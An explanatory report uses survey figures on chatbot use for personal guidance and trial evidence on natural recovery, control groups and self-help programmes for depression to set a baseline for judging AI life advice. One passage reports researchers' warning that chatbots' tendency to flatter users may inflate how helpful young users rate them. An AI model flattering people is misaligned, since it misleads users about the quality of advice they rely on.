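# How well lay advice and self-help work, as a baseline for judging AI life guidance

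## What is AI life guidance, and where would its users otherwise turn?

AI life guidance is advice or support on personal matters from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. People ask chatbots whether to take a job, how to make up with a sister after a quarrel, how to sleep better, or what to do about a low mood. Before chatbots, they took the same questions to friends, self-help books, helplines and support groups, and many still do. Researchers have been testing several of these older kinds of help for decades, and their findings provide a baseline for judging AI guidance.

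Judging AI life guidance requires a baseline because its value depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without it. The counterfactual differs from user to user. A chatbot that helps a little is a gain for someone who would otherwise have lain awake worrying, but it may be a loss for someone who would otherwise have called a sensible friend.

### What the term covers

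*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives a workable definition. It counts conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their own lives, and excludes requests for objective information or general opinions. An automated classifier found about 38,000 such conversations among roughly 639,000 from March and April 2026, or 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. AI life guidance is slightly broader, because it also includes people who want to talk through a bad day without asking what to do about it.

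*An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* distinguishes general chatbots from apps such as Wysa and Woebot, which companies design specifically for mental health. The results of a trial of such an app do not automatically apply to general chatbots, which answer questions on any subject. General chatbots are also the more popular choice for mental health concerns. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) asked 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 to name up to three places they turn with such concerns, and 343 picked general AI tools while 111 picked mental health chatbots.

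Technical advice on medical, legal or financial questions also falls outside the term. The question of how much notice a landlord must give has a correct answer, so one can judge the advice by its accuracy, whereas advice on whether to move out is judged by how the person fares afterwards. Both kinds often come up in the same conversation, but surveys of one are little help in understanding the other. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports that 35% of UK adults have used AI for advice or information on problems such as money, benefits, housing or the law, but most of that use is probably technical.

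### How many people use it

In the newest British poll on the subject, 21% of 2,000 adults said they use chatbots for personal guidance, and the share was 42% among Generation Z adults. Of the users, 54% found the chatbot more helpful than their family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. The research firm Opinium ran the poll for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, which released it in October 2026. These figures are from Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

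An Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 found a similar figure to Opinium's (Enock and Margetts, 2026, *Large Language Models in the UK*). Among those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 31% turned to it very often or occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or asking for help with an important decision. Weekly users were about 68% of the sample, so this is roughly 21% of everyone surveyed. The similarity to Opinium's figure is partly coincidence, because 93% of the online panel used for the survey had tried a chatbot, whereas a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, put the national figure at 58%.

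Surveys that ask about a wider range of uses find more users. In a survey of 2,028 people for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, 33% had used AI in the past year for emotional purposes, which included companionship and social interaction. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so most of that third used it this way less than once a week.

It is hard to say how fast use is growing among British adults. Ipsos polled 2,189 of them online in July 2025 and found that 18% had used AI for advice on personal problems (*Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, 2025). The rise from 18% to 21% is small enough that a change in question wording could explain it.

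For the United States, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the figure at 27% of adult internet users, based on a May 2026 survey. That group includes people who only wanted entertainment. Of the group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about 14% of adult internet users. The share of messages is smaller. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Newsday, "self-expression", a category covering casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, had reached 9% of ChatGPT messages by June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024.

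Growth is clearest among young people. In early 2025, 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous, according to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). By November 2025 the share was 19.2%, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The second survey added "stressed" to the list of feelings, which may explain some of the rise. About the same share of its respondents, 19.8%, had received professional counselling.

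### Where else people turn

A person with a problem and no chatbot has several options, and researchers have studied some of them far more than others.

- Doing nothing, which usually means waiting to see whether the problem passes.
- Friends and family, who have no training but know the person and often the other people involved.
- Books and websites. Working through a written self-help text to relieve a problem is called bibliotherapy. Self-help is guided if a human supporter keeps in regular contact with the reader, and unguided if the reader works alone.
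- Online communities, where strangers answer one another's questions.
- Peer supporters, whose qualification is having lived through a similar problem.
- Lay counsellors, who belong to no mental health profession but have trained, usually for days or weeks, to deliver a defined kind of help.
- Professionals, such as psychologists, doctors and qualified therapists.

Ueda and colleagues provide the best evidence on which of these sources people turn to for mental health concerns, which they defined broadly, from personal difficulties to diagnosed conditions. Of their 1,805 respondents, 60% named family among their three choices and 58% named friends. Only 19% named general AI tools, fewer than named human counsellors, social media or search engines, and 13% said they turn to no one. The sample came from a commercial online panel in which 70% had seen a mental health professional at some point,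 so it probably overstates how often people turn to professionals. The survey also provides little information about books, peer supporters or lay counsellors, which were not among the main sources, although they have been tested in more trials than any other alternative except professional treatment.

People rank these sources in much the same order when asked which they trust. For advice on personal relationships, Enock and Margetts found that 90% of respondents trusted friends and family at least somewhat, 78% trusted experts, 48% online search, 38% chatbots and 18% social media. Young Europeans also put people they know first, though they rank chatbots higher. In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25, reported in Insurance Journal (2026), 68% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with friends and 61% with parents. A chatbot came next at 51%, ahead of healthcare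 professionals (49%) and psychologists (37%).

Professional help is often not a real alternative. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* reports that 55% of American adults with a mental illness receive no professional services. McBain and colleagues report that 40% of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year went untreated. Free help is also in short supply. AdviceUK found that, for at least one problem, 31% of British adults who sought free, independent advice could not get it, were still waiting or had waited more than a month. Anthropic's researchers found that some users told Claude they were asking it because they could not afford or reach a professional.

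In *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, the polling firm Verasight asked 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support whether they would have someone else to talk to if the chatbot were gone. Just over half (53%) said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a professional, and 17% said they had nobody. The remaining 8% said they did not use a chatbot for this after all. The sample is small, with a margin of error of almost seven percentage points.

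However, people who have someone to talk to don't always talk to them. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young users had told nobody that they took such problems to a chatbot, and 39% of Elon University's respondents had told AI things they would not tell other people. Without AI, some of these users would have talked to no one, even though a friend was available.

Ueda and colleagues found that people already seeing a professional had about twice the odds of using AI for mental health support as people who had never seen one. People with no one to confide in were slightly less likely to use it than people who had someone, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

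It is less clear whether AI replaces professional help. Among the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional, 28% said they now went less often than before they started using AI, 14% went more often and 57% saw no change. But most of those who went less often had already left treatment, and some of them may have finished it. Among those still in counselling, 26% went more often and 16% less often. A survey taken at a single time can't show whether AI use affects how often people see professionals or the other way round.

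### Why approval cannot show benefit

In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who took mental health advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warned that this might reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice. People rate human help highly too. In AdviceUK's polling, 74% of those who got free, independent advice said it had solved their problem, improved their situation or stopped it getting worse. Neither figure is evidence of the kind of benefit that matters here, and a trial by the UK AI Security Institute and others illustrates why.

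*AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a Japanese summary on the site ぱふぅ家のホームページ, describes a study in which 6,474 British adults talked to an AI system for 20 minutes. Some asked for advice on their health, work or relationships, while the others chatted about hobbies and interests. Well-being rose in both groups straight after the conversation. A survey of only the advice group at that point would probably have recorded a success. Two to three weeks later the gain had disappeared in both groups, and the researchers found no lasting advantage for those who had received advice.

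A user who says a chatbot helped is comparing how they feel now with how they felt when they asked. To know whether it helped, they would need to know how they would feel now if they hadn't asked, which nobody can observe. Studies in which people rate AI and human advice side by side have the same problem.

### The randomised trial and the effect size

A randomised trial estimates what would have happened without the help, though only for groups and never for a single person. Researchers recruit people with a problem, choose at random who gets the help, and measure everyone again later. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in things nobody thought to measure, such as how determined people are to get better. The people who do not get the help form the control group, and their results provide the estimate. The control group may get nothing, a place on a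 waiting list or some other activity, and the choice affects the result.

Trials measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers convert the gap between the groups into a common unit, the effect size, or standardised mean difference:

d = (average of the control group − average of the helped group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their group's average. When d is calculated this way and high scores are bad, a positive d means the helped group did better. Some authors instead report g, which is d adjusted slightly for small samples.

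Suppose both groups start at an average of 15 on a depression scale with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two months later, the control group averages 12 and the helped group 10.5. The gap is 1.5 points, and 1.5 / 5 gives d = 0.3. Anyone who looked only at the helped group would see a fall of 4.5 points and credit the help with all of it, which is three times its real effect.

What does 0.3 amount to for a person? Pick one person at random from each group. If scores follow the usual bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the difference between the two people averages 1.5 points, but it has a standard deviation of its own, 5 × √2, or about 7.1. The chance that the helped person has the better score is therefore

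Φ(1.5 / 7.1) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.58

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. So the helped person comes out ahead about 58% of the time, against 50% if the help did nothing. That is a modest edge. It may still be worth having if the help is cheap and reaches millions of people.

Any such number is an average, so a gain of 1.5 points could mean that everyone improved a little, or that one person in five improved by 7.5 points and the rest not at all. It is also an estimate. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around d = 0.3 runs from about 0.02 to 0.58, or from almost no gain to a substantial one. With 1,000 in each group, it narrows to between 0.21 and 0.39. Few trials of self-help or lay counselling are that large, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes of many trials and give more weight to the more precise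 ones.

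## How much do people improve without help, and how does the control group change the result?

An effect size depends as much on how the control group does as on how the helped group does. Control groups usually improve, and some kinds improve more than others, so an effect size of 0.8 means little unless we know what the control group received.

### Why people improve anyway

Many problems pass, as when a quarrel ends or someone finds a new job. *Observational studies of depression in primary care*, a review, describes a study in which half of the depressed patients whose circumstances improved recovered within four months. Their rate of recovery was 2.3 times that of the other patients.

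People also tend to ask for help when they feel worst. Moods go up and down, so someone who signs up for a programme in a bad week will probably feel better a few weeks later, whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Trials strengthen it by admitting only people who score above some threshold. Its expected size is easy to work out:

expected later score = population average + r × (first score − population average)

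Suppose a population averages 8 points on a depression scale, with a standard deviation of 5, and two measurements of the same people have a correlation of r = 0.7. A group that averages 15 at sign-up will average 8 + 0.7 × 7 = 12.9 later. That is a fall of 2.1 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, even if nobody's usual level has changed.

Finally, people in control groups look for other help. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled the control groups of 107 trials of digital programmes for depression. In the trials that reported these figures, an average of 45% of participants were taking antidepressants and 52% had been in psychotherapy at some point.

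*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials, covering eight conditions, that had randomly assigned people to no treatment, a placebo or a real treatment. The untreated groups improved by 0.24 standard deviations, the placebo groups by 0.44 and the treated groups by 1.01. So about a quarter of the improvement in treated patients would have happened anyway, and another fifth came with the placebo. The share that would have happened anyway varied a lot by condition. Untreated patients with insomnia did not improve, while for depression the share was 35%, though that figure is based on only 42 untreated patients.

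### How often depression clears up untreated

Most research on natural recovery concerns depression, which is more serious than many of the problems people take to a chatbot. *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (Whiteford, Harris and colleagues, 2012) used 19 studies to model how many adults seen in primary care stop meeting the criteria for depression without treatment. It estimated that 23% do so within three months, 32% within six months and 53% within a year.

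A newer paper, *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?* (Hides, Chan and colleagues, 2022), gives a lower estimate. It pooled 16 trials with waiting lists and found that 12.5% of the people waiting recovered within 4 to 12 weeks (95% confidence interval about 8% to 18%). The two results are compatible, because half of the 16 trials lasted eight weeks or less, and Whiteford and colleagues also found less recovery on waiting lists than in primary care. The samples Whiteford and colleagues used probably contained too many mild and moderate cases, so severe depression may clear up less often than their figures suggest.

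Trials often count "response", which usually means a person's symptoms have at least halved. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials with 41,480 adults. The response rate was 39% in therapy, 16% on waiting lists and 19% in usual care, with an average of 17% across the two kinds of control group. So of every 39 people who respond during therapy, about 17 would have responded without it, assuming therapy prevents nobody from responding. Young people do better in control groups. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021) found response rates of 24% in control groups and 39% with therapy.

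Control groups keep improving for months. Tong and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.36 standard deviations in the first eight weeks, 0.55 between weeks 9 and 24, and 0.81 between weeks 25 and 48. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often, reduced the last two figures to 0.40 and 0.57. In the first eight weeks, groups with severe symptoms improved by 0.57, those with moderate symptoms by 0.32, and those with mild symptoms by 0.12, which could be due to chance. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern, because people whose first scores are further from the average tend to move further towards it when measured again.

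### What each control group removes

Participants in a no-treatment control group know that they will get no help from the trial. Comparing a programme with this group removes natural recovery and regression to the mean from the measured effect. The effect still includes the influence of the programme's content, the attention people received and their expectation of getting better. Disappointment in the control group may also contribute, because people who feel deprived of treatment may take a gloomier view of how they are doing, as Krogsbøll and colleagues point out.

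**Waiting list.** Participants get nothing now but will get the programme when the trial ends. Researchers like this because nobody goes without help for good. Comparing the programme with a waiting list removes the same things from the result as comparing it with no treatment, but leaves in any effect of the waiting itself. The comparison can be realistic, since *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes that long waits are normal in Britain's National Health Service. But people who take a problem to a chatbot would rarely otherwise be waiting to use one.

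In a **usual care** control group, participants use whatever services they would have used anyway, so the comparison subtracts the benefit of those services as well as any improvement without help. According to Munder, Geisshüsler and colleagues, this is the most common control in trials of psychotherapy for depression. Its weakness is that the care varies widely. *Care-as-usual control groups across different settings in randomized trials* (2019) reports a range from no treatment at all to specialist mental health care. The effects of therapy measured against usual care also differed considerably between countries.

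An **attention or neutral conversation control** gives participants as much time and contact as the helped group, without the ingredient under test. Psychotherapy researchers call a convincing version a psychological placebo. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of attention and, if participants believe in the placebo, of expectation, which leaves the effect of the specific content, such as the advice or the exercises. The chats about hobbies had a similar role in the British AI trial described earlier.

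The effect of particular techniques may be small. Tong and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of supportive talking therapy, which attributed nearly a third of the improvement in depression to natural recovery and nearly half to general factors such as attention and support, leaving about a sixth for particular techniques. Whether a trial should control for attention depends on the question. Someone with nobody to talk to benefits from the attention as well as the advice, so a trial that controls for attention understates their total gain.

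Expectation is harder to control for in studies of conversations than in studies of pills. A patient can take a pill without knowing whether it is real, but people know whether they are getting advice or chatting about hobbies. If the chat seems pointless, they will expect less from it. Participants may also report feeling better out of politeness, so part of the 0.20 gap that Krogsbøll and colleagues found between placebo and no treatment may not be real relief.

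Some control groups get **another active form of help**, such as a different programme, a book or a counsellor. The trial then measures only the difference between the two kinds of help, so a result near zero could mean that both work or that neither does. In *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems*, therapy had an effect of 0.77 in trials with untreated controls and 0.71 in trials with waiting lists, but only 0.21 in trials with active controls.

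### Do waiting lists inflate effects?

In those prison trials, a waiting list and no treatment produced nearly the same results. For depression, there is better evidence that they differ. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) combined 49 trials with 2,730 people in a network meta-analysis. If some trials test a therapy against a waiting list and others test it against no treatment, this method can estimate how the two control groups compare.

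The Mental Elf's *It's all in the control group* reports that cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, multiplied the odds of response by 6.26 compared with a waiting list, by 2.36 compared with no treatment and by 1.65 compared with a psychological placebo. The odds are the number of people who respond divided by the number who do not. The 1.65 figure was uncertain enough that the therapy might have had no advantage over the placebo.

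Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55, roughly converts it into an effect size. The therapy's effect sizes are then 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively.

The odds of response were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list. Taken literally, that is hard to believe, because it would make no treatment almost as good as the therapy in Cuijpers and colleagues' trials. If 16% of people respond on a waiting list, their odds are 16/84, or 0.19. Multiplying by 2.9 gives odds of 0.55, or a response rate of 36%.

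Small trials with unusually strong results probably explain part of the gap. The gap was no longer statistically significant once Furukawa and colleagues tried to correct for publication bias. In an earlier version of the same work, *Waiting list may be a 'nocebo' condition in psychotherapy trials*, Noma, Honyashiki and colleagues removed 12 trials that were skewing the comparison of therapy with waiting lists. The ratio fell to 1.3, which was compatible with no difference.

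A later, larger analysis, *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021), again found a difference, though a smaller one than 2.9. It covered 123 trials and 12,596 people. The odds of response were 1.93 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list, 2.03 times as high with a psychological placebo and 2.66 times as high with a placebo pill. By the same calculation as before, a ratio of 1.93 turns a 16% response rate into 27%.

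Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues compared trials that used waiting lists with trials that used usual care. The average effect of therapy was 0.95 in the waiting-list trials and 0.63 in the usual-care trials. People in therapy improved by about the same amount in both, but people on waiting lists improved by only 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for those in usual care. So the difference came mainly from the control groups. It remained after they adjusted for the type of therapy, the participants and how the trials had recruited them. Usual care may simply help people, so this does not prove that waiting holds them back.

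The pattern also appears in disorders other than depression. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025) covers 375 trials for a range of disorders and reports effect sizes above 0.94 against waiting lists, compared with 0.22 to 1.13 against usual care. Some of that difference comes from the disorders studied, because researchers used waiting lists mostly in trials for anxiety, eating disorders and trauma.

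Self-help programmes do not always produce better results than a waiting list. In *Evaluation of Two Web-Based Interventions (REMOTION and Res-Up!)* (2026), two web programmes for people waiting for psychotherapy did no better than the control group on most outcomes.

### Why waiting might slow recovery

The usual explanation is that people on a waiting list put off helping themselves because they know a programme is coming and take the wait as an instruction to hold off. People who know they will get nothing have more reason to look for help elsewhere. Furukawa and colleagues also suggested that those waiting may have a motive to stay depressed, so that they still qualify for the therapy they wanted. They thought a waiting list might be a "nocebo", the harmful counterpart of a placebo.

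Tong and colleagues reject the idea that being on a waiting list slows improvement, because people on the waiting lists in their trials improved by 0.23 standard deviations in the first eight weeks and 0.29 between weeks 9 and 24. This is a weak objection, because those people might have improved more if they hadn't been on a waiting list.

Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013) tested the explanation directly in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*. They recruited 185 problem drinkers through Toronto newspapers and sent all of them the same personalised feedback on their drinking. They told a randomly chosen half that this feedback was the programme, and the rest that it was some information while they waited four weeks for the programme.

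Four weeks later, 28% of those who thought they had received the programme were drinking within safe limits, against 14% of those who thought they were waiting. The researchers had not planned to use that measure, and the three they had planned showed no overall difference. Among people who had already begun to change their drinking when they joined, those who thought they were waiting had 21 drinks a week at the end, while those who thought they had received the programme had about 15. Among people less ready to change, both groups had about 25. This would fit with waiting holding back people who would otherwise have acted, but the trial was small and exploratory. People may also read feedback more carefully when they believe it is the real programme. If so, the difference arose because that belief helped one group, not because waiting held back the other.

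*Internet psychotherapeutic interventions for anxiety disorders* suggests other possible explanations. People may overstate their symptoms at the end of the wait to justify getting the treatment, or they may lose heart because they have agreed not to start any other treatment. Overstated symptoms would inflate the programme's measured effect even if waiting did people no harm.

### One programme against five control groups

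Suppose the average depression score of people in a programme falls from 15 to 9, and the standard deviation is 5. The table shows the effect researchers would report with each control group. The improvements on the waiting list and in usual care are close to those that Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues found, and the other figures are invented.

| Control group | Its average at the end | Gap | Effect size |
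|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 13 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No treatment | 12.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Usual care | 12 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Neutral conversation | 11 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Another programme | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |

The programme is equally good in every row. A randomly chosen person from the helped group has a 71% chance of a better score than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list, but only a 56% chance of a better score than a randomly chosen person in another programme.

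Waiting lists also make trials cheaper, because larger effects can be detected with fewer people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8, researchers need about 25 people in each group, whereas an effect of 0.2 requires about 400. Self-help results need particular care, because Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues found that trials with waiting lists tested guided self-help more often than trials with usual care did.

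## How well do self-help books and programmes work?

Self-help is more like a chatbot in practical terms than any other older kind of help. It is cheap and private, people can use it at any hour, and usually nobody checks whether they follow its advice. Most trials have tested it on people with symptoms of depression, so the evidence is much better for low mood than for family quarrels or choices between jobs.

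### What a programme asks people to do

*Feeling Good*, by the American psychiatrist David Burns, is one of the few self-help books sold to the public that researchers have tested. It teaches readers to use cognitive behavioural therapy on themselves. They score their mood on a checklist, write down the thoughts that come with a low mood, and look for errors in them, such as treating one mistake as proof of being a failure. Next to each thought they write a more realistic reply. In other exercises, readers who have stopped doing things plan their day, carry out the plan and note how much satisfaction each activity gave them.

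The trials of *Feeling Good* lasted about four weeks, but the book itself is not divided into weekly lessons. Many later programmes are. One of them is the Wellbeing Course, an eight-week online programme for anxiety and depression, which Titov, Dear and colleagues (2013) tested in *Improving Adherence and Clinical Outcomes in Self-Guided Internet Treatment*. It has five lessons:

- Week 1 explains how thoughts, behaviour and physical symptoms keep anxiety and depression going.
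- Week 2 teaches people to notice unrealistic thoughts and correct them.
- Week 4 covers ways to calm the body and return to enjoyable activities.
- Week 5 is about facing avoided situations in small steps, starting with the easier ones.
- Week 7 deals with preventing a relapse.

The weeks in between give people more time for the hardest skills. Each lesson has about 60 slides of 50 words, so the course is only about 15,000 words. Most of the effort is in the homework, which is to practise the skills in daily life.

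Some early programmes also responded to what people typed. *Overcoming Depression on the Internet (ODIN)* (Clarke, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes a website with a "Thought Helper". The user typed in a negative thought, the site looked for the closest matches in a list of 200, and the user picked one. The site then offered two to five replies that were more positive, which the user could adapt.

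### Early results

*Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms* (Morgan and Jorm, 2008) reviewed the early research on bibliotherapy. The effect was d = 0.77 in one meta-analysis of 17 trials, and 1.36 in another of six trials of *Feeling Good*. By the calculation used earlier, a randomly chosen reader of *Feeling Good* would score better than a randomly chosen member of the control group 83% of the time.

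That is too good to be true. In the meta-analysis by Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues described earlier, therapy had an average effect of 0.95 in trials with waiting lists. Taken at face value, these results would mean that reading a self-help book works better than seeing a therapist. Both early meta-analyses also used control groups that were waiting for the same help, which tends to inflate effects. Morgan and Jorm add that the *Feeling Good* trials were small and of limited quality, and that the bibliotherapy trials had always involved some contact with professionals, so they did not test what happens when someone buys a book and reads it alone.

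### Later results

Cuijpers, Donker and colleagues (2011), in *Self-Guided Psychological Treatment for Depressive Symptoms*, found seven trials, with 1,362 participants in total, in which people had no contact with a therapist, coach or researcher during the programme. The average effect size was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.42). Six trials tested internet programmes. The seventh gave depressed patients a personalised set of booklets and lowered the average more than any other trial.

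Karyotaki, Riper and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, obtained the original data on 3,876 people from 13 of the 16 trials they found. Having each person's scores let them analyse every trial in the same way and check whether some people benefited more than others. The average effect was 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37), and for every eight people offered a programme, about one more responded than would have without it. The benefit did not differ significantly by age, sex, education or severity of depression.

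A third meta-analysis, *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, found an effect of 0.31 in 34 trials. Correcting for publication bias lowered it to 0.23.

The largest analysis, *The effectiveness of self-guided interventions in adults with depressive symptoms* (Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, 2024), pooled 92 trials with 16,706 participants and found a higher effect of 0.53. It used a looser definition of "self-guided", which allowed weekly calls from a person who gave encouragement but not therapy, and it included books and phone apps. It rated only 12 of the trials as having a low risk of bias, and the effect in those was 0.43. Two methods of correcting for publication bias reduced the overall effect to 0.29 and 0.33, while a third left it almost unchanged, at 0.52.

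The benefit also fades. Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues found an effect of 0.32 between six and twelve months after people joined the trials. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to between 0.17 and 0.24, and none of the corrected estimates was clearly different from zero.

### Why the effects shrank

Part of the explanation is the choice of control group, and part is who took part. Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues had enough trials to compare these directly:

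| Comparisons in which | Number | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| the control group was on a waiting list | 53 | 0.71 |
| the control group had usual care | 28 | 0.35 |
| the control group had something else, such as attention | 30 | 0.42 |
| participants came from the community | 71 | 0.61 |
| participants came from clinics | 14 | 0.35 |
| participants came through screening or other routes | 26 | 0.42 |

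The effect against a waiting list is close to the early figure of 0.77, and the effect against usual care is half as large. So self-help may be no less effective than it was in the early trials, and later effects may look smaller because researchers have compared it with usual care, a more demanding comparison than a waiting list.

People who answer an advertisement for a self-help trial have already decided that they want to try self-help. Patients invited by a doctor may be less keen, and they often have other treatment already. The effect of recruitment is hard to separate from the effect of the control group, because trials that recruit differently also tend to use different control groups. In the seven trials that Cuijpers, Donker and colleagues pooled, all those with a usual-care control group had recruited patients through health services, and all the others had recruited from the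 general population.

Karyotaki and colleagues found no significant difference by control group or recruitment, but they had only 13 trials to compare, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

The size of the early trials also matters. With 20 people in each group, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least about 0.64. If the real effect is 0.3, any trial of that size that finds a significant benefit from the book has overestimated the effect at least twofold. Publication bias favours these significant results, so the published average is too high. Larger trials can reach significance without overestimating the effect so much.

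The move from paper to screens probably explains less. Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues found an effect of 0.65 for written materials and 0.44 for web programmes, so the move may have lowered the average a little, but they did not adjust this comparison for differences in control groups or participants.

### A trial in ordinary medical care

The most sobering result comes from REEACT, a British trial that Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) describe in *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*. They recruited 691 depressed patients from 83 general practices in England, all of whom could have their doctor's usual care. A randomly chosen third also got Beating the Blues, a commercial programme with eight sessions of about 50 minutes, and another third got MoodGYM, a free programme with six shorter sessions. Both had worked in trials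 run by their developers, and official British guidelines recommended such programmes.

After four months, 50% of the Beating the Blues group, 49% of the MoodGYM group and 44% of the group given usual care alone were still above the threshold for depression. The effect sizes were −0.08 for Beating the Blues and −0.01 for MoodGYM, where negative values mean that the programme group did slightly worse. Gilbody and colleagues caution that the trial could have missed a small benefit. But the upper limits of the confidence intervals were only 0.12 and 0.19, so the trial is evidence against even the average benefit of 0.27 that Karyotaki and colleagues found.

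At twelve months, 30% of the MoodGYM group were still depressed, compared with 40% in usual care. By two years the difference was no longer statistically significant. With two programmes tested on several outcomes at several dates, one good result could easily be luck.

Few patients used the programmes much. About a fifth never logged in. The median patient completed two sessions of Beating the Blues or one of MoodGYM, and for each programme, fewer than one in five of those who started it finished. This was despite regular phone calls from trained technicians, who encouraged patients and sorted out computer problems. Patients answered about three calls on average, and the average talking time was only about six minutes.

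Gilbody and colleagues concluded that low use was the main reason for the result. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Around 80% of the patients were taking antidepressants, and 19% of the usual care group said they had also used computerised therapy, either on their own initiative or because a doctor or mental health professional recommended it. Both would make it harder for the programmes to improve on usual care.

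More than a decade earlier, ODIN, the website with the Thought Helper, had done no better. Clarke and colleagues sent brochures to almost 14,000 members of an American health plan, and 299 joined the trial, or about 2%. The website had no overall effect on depression compared with usual care. The most common number of visits was one. People with milder symptoms seemed to benefit, with an effect of 0.48 after 32 weeks, but this subgroup had only 63 people, and the researchers found the benefit by exploring subgroups after seeing no overall effect.

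### How much does giving up matter?

Most people who start a self-help programme alone do not finish it. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites a review of computer-based programmes by Richards and Richardson, in which 72% of people finished with a therapist's guidance, 65% with administrative support and 26% with no support. Completion is probably even lower outside trials. According to Titov and colleagues, more than 90% of users of public self-help websites typically leave after two sessions.

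Trials normally count everyone who was offered the programme, including those who never opened it. If people who don't use it gain nothing, then

effect of the offer = share who use it × effect on those who use it

Suppose a programme improves its users' scores by 0.6 standard deviations. If 72% of participants use it, the average effect in the trial will be 0.43. If 26% use it, the average effect will be 0.16, although the programme helps its users just as much. The second figure is the right one for a health service deciding whether to offer the programme to all its patients, but it is too low for someone who is sure to do the exercises.

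Karyotaki and colleagues found that people who completed more sessions had fewer symptoms at the end, but they point out that people who feel better may find it easier to continue. People who finish things may also recover faster anyway, so the finding does not show that people would do much better if they kept going. In the ODIN trial, the number of visits did not predict how people fared.

An experiment that changes how much people use a programme is better evidence. Titov and colleagues randomly assigned 257 people to the Wellbeing Course with automated emails, the course without them, or a waiting list. The emails, sent at least twice a week, reminded people about unread lessons, praised progress and explained that the skills take practice. With the emails, 58% read all five lessons within eight weeks, compared with 36% without them. Both course groups ended with fewer symptoms than the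 waiting list. Although the emails greatly increased completion, they improved results only among people who had started with high levels of both anxiety and depression.

### What does a human helper add?

For depression, guided self-help, with regular contact by phone, email or chat, seems to work about as well as ordinary therapy. *Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* describes a 2019 network meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues, which combined 155 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy. The analysis found no significant differences between individual, group and phone therapy and guided self-help.

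Self-help programmes seem to work better with a helper, although it is hard to say how much better. *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions* reports on an analysis of guided internet programmes with data on 4,889 people from 24 trials. The odds of response were 2.49 times as high as in the control groups, which converts to an effect size of about 0.5. For unguided programmes, Karyotaki and colleagues found odds 1.95 times as high, which converts to 0.37. The two analyses defined response differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to what a helper adds. The conversion may also overstate the effect of both kinds of programme, since the effect that Karyotaki and colleagues measured directly was only 0.27.

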